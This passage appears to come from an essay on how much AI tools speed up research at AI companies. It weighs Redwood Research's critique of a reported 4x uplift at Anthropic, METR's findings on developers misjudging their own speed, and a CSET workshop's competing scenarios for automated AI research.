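Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from an AI safety organisation, disputes this. It takes an uplift of 4 to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything 4 times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. If software accounts for two thirds of AI progress and improves with labour speed to the power of 0.55, a labour speedup of $X$ speeds up overall progress by

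$$\tfrac{2}{3}X^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

For an $X$ of 4 this is about 1.75, and it reaches 2 at an $X$ of 5.3, far below 40. The author also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Those would give 1.3 or 2.1 for an $X$ of 4, so whether a real fourfold speedup counts as a doubling can depend on the exponent alone.

Much of this dispute may come from what the figure of 4 measures. According to the post, almost nothing about the survey is public, including its wording. Suppose Anthropic's staff meant that AI was worth having 4 times as many colleagues. The AI Futures Model takes the equivalent speed to be the square root of the number of workers, so this would be like working twice as fast. The post's formula then makes overall progress 1.3 times as fast, the same as Anthropic's statement implies. Forty times as many colleagues would be like working 6.3 times as fast, which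 makes overall progress 2.2 times as fast. On this reading, Anthropic's claim about needing ten times as much uplift is nearly right.

If staff were instead thinking of the time saved on their new tasks, as METR suspects, the company's progress would have sped up even less.

The post's author doubts that staff were working as if 4 times as fast and guesses, with low confidence, that the figure was 1.55. With that figure, the same formula gives a speedup in overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. If the author came to believe in a true fourfold speedup, their median date for the Automated Coder would move from about four years away to 1.3 years away.

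The author also objects to Anthropic's argument that any acceleration before Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, and so doesn't count against the new one. If weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

Anthropic has continued to report that its models fall short. In June 2026, it said Mythos 5 was on the expected trend and well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research. The Claude Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), published in July, also put that model below the threshold for acceleration. In September, the company still found no sustained AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress.

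METR's assessment a month later is closer to a doubling than it may seem. Its central estimates were that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase, which would mean AI had raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. METR's range was wide enough that the two findings are compatible, and neither shows that AI's contribution is small.

### More code than finished software

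Workplace data suggest that people can be right about their own output and still give a forecaster the wrong number. *Vibe Coding* reports that most people in a 2025 survey by DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, felt that AI had made them more productive. By May 2026, individual developers in the Faros data still showed gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster.

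Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap later in the development process, between coding and releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A developer who said she was doing nearly three times as much could have been telling the truth, even though her users got only 1.3 times as many releases. The 30% could understate the gain, since each release may contain more than it used to, but the download figures give little sign that users found the software much more valuable.

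These studies don't show how quickly an AI company improves its algorithms. A laboratory can use a rough script for one experiment and throw it away, so its code may need less review than code that a company sells. The laboratory also has to wait for chips, which an ordinary software company mostly doesn't. But the studies suggest how large estimates of uplift and modest measures of progress could both be accurate.

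### Correcting for the error

METR's early-2025 slowdown doesn't contradict a speedup with much better tools a year later. Its more lasting result is that people can misjudge their own speed even just after doing the work. The developers thought that AI had cut their time to 0.80 of what it would have been, when it had raised it to 1.19. Their error factor was

$$\frac{1.19}{0.80} \approx 1.49.$$

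If the researchers in Forethought's interviews overestimated by the same factor, their average estimate of a 5x speedup should be about 3.4x. In AI 2027's calculation from those interviews, this would lower the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher from 25 to 17. Other figures from the same trial give different corrections.

| Basis for the correction | Error factor | A speedup of 5 becomes |
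|---|---|---|
| Developers' estimate after the work | 1.49 | 3.4 |
| The same, if AI really added only 2% to the time | 1.28 | 3.9 |
| The same, if AI really added 39% | 1.74 | 2.9 |
| Developers' forecasts before the work | 1.57 | 3.2 |
| Machine learning experts' forecasts | 1.92 | 2.6 |

The interviewees were imagining work they hadn't done, so the last two rows are arguably closer to their situation. But there are several reasons not to apply any of these corrections mechanically.

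The trial tested AI at only one level of ability, so it doesn't directly show how to correct estimates of larger speedups. The developers' error can be expressed as a factor of 1.5 or as 39 percentage points of the original time. A speedup of 5 means taking 20% of the original time, and adding 39 points makes that 59%, a speedup of only 1.7. Even an AI that did everything instantly would count as a speedup of 2.6. Adding 39 points therefore makes little sense for large gains, a problem that dividing by 1.5 avoids.

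The causes of the developers' error may also not apply to Forethought's estimate. The developers worked alongside AI all day, which some found easier, and they may not have noticed the time they spent waiting for it or correcting its code. In Forethought's scenario, AI workers do the research, and the estimate depends mainly on how much a shortage of compute would slow them down. METR's trial provides no evidence about that.

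It isn't clear whether people estimate large gains more or less accurately than small ones. Someone who sees an agent finish a week's work overnight has stronger evidence of a speedup than someone who may have saved ten minutes on a two-hour task. But people who have stopped doing such work by hand will find it harder to remember how long it took, and in METR's 2026 survey the highest estimates looked least convincing.

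Finally, the factor of 1.5 comes from a single study of 16 people. METR notes that surveys have generally found larger effects of AI on productivity than experiments have, which is consistent with people overestimating. But most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so improvements in AI may explain some of the gap.

A more cautious forecaster could treat a factor of 1.5 as a plausible size for the error without assuming its direction, since questions about bottlenecks may have made the interviewees' answers too low. The speedup of 5 then becomes a range from about 3.4 to 7.4. The five researchers' averages varied much more, from 2.2 to 20, so a forecast for the fully automated company depends more on which researchers are asked than on whether they are all somewhat biased.

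The correction matters more for present-day uplift. Dividing Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 by 1.49 gives 1.34, which cuts the gain from 1 to 0.34. If the gain still doubles every five months, the Automated Coder arrives in 29 months instead of 21. The same correction would turn 1.4, the lowest median answer in METR's survey, into 0.94, a small slowdown. A slowdown is hard to believe for people who chose their own tools in 2026, which suggests that the factor from early 2025 is too large for at least some later estimates.

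### Whether more data would settle the disagreement

Better trials would narrow the range of estimates for current uplift, but they might not lead forecasters to agree on what happens next. Toner and colleagues reached this conclusion in their January 2026 report on a workshop held the previous July by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found that participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed.

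In one scenario, AI takes over more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and a 20% gain eventually becomes 10-fold and then 1,000-fold. A second starts the same way, but improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off even though AI does most of the work. In a third, AI never manages certain parts of the job, and those parts limit the overall pace. In the last, people keep discovering that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make, so they stay central even if progress is fast.

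All four are compatible with the trials and surveys so far. Each allows for AI slowing experts down in early 2025 and speeding many people up a year later, with review taking up some of the time saved. Their predictions differ greatly only once AI does far more of the work, which is also why the AI Futures Model's $\rho$ is hard to estimate.

Toner and colleagues give examples of evidence that each side can explain away, such as AI models' struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can reply that the models need better software tools and will soon catch up. METR's slowdown can be interpreted in the same two ways, since the models' lack of unwritten knowledge about a large project could also reflect either limited general intelligence or a temporary lack of good tools.

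The workshop's participants still wanted more data, and Toner and colleagues suggest measures that would distinguish between the pictures better than another measure of coding speed. The last picture would gain support if researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work as AI took over the old ones. A company could also track how much of its experiment compute goes to experiments that AI designed, or how quickly it is reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

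Their pessimism applies less to disagreements about the present. Redwood Research's post gives a specific uplift figure that would change its author's forecast, and the size of that change. The author also guesses that some people at Anthropic would push back their own forecast dates if uplift turned out to be much lower than they think. Forecasters who commit to such changes in advance will find it harder to explain away the result.
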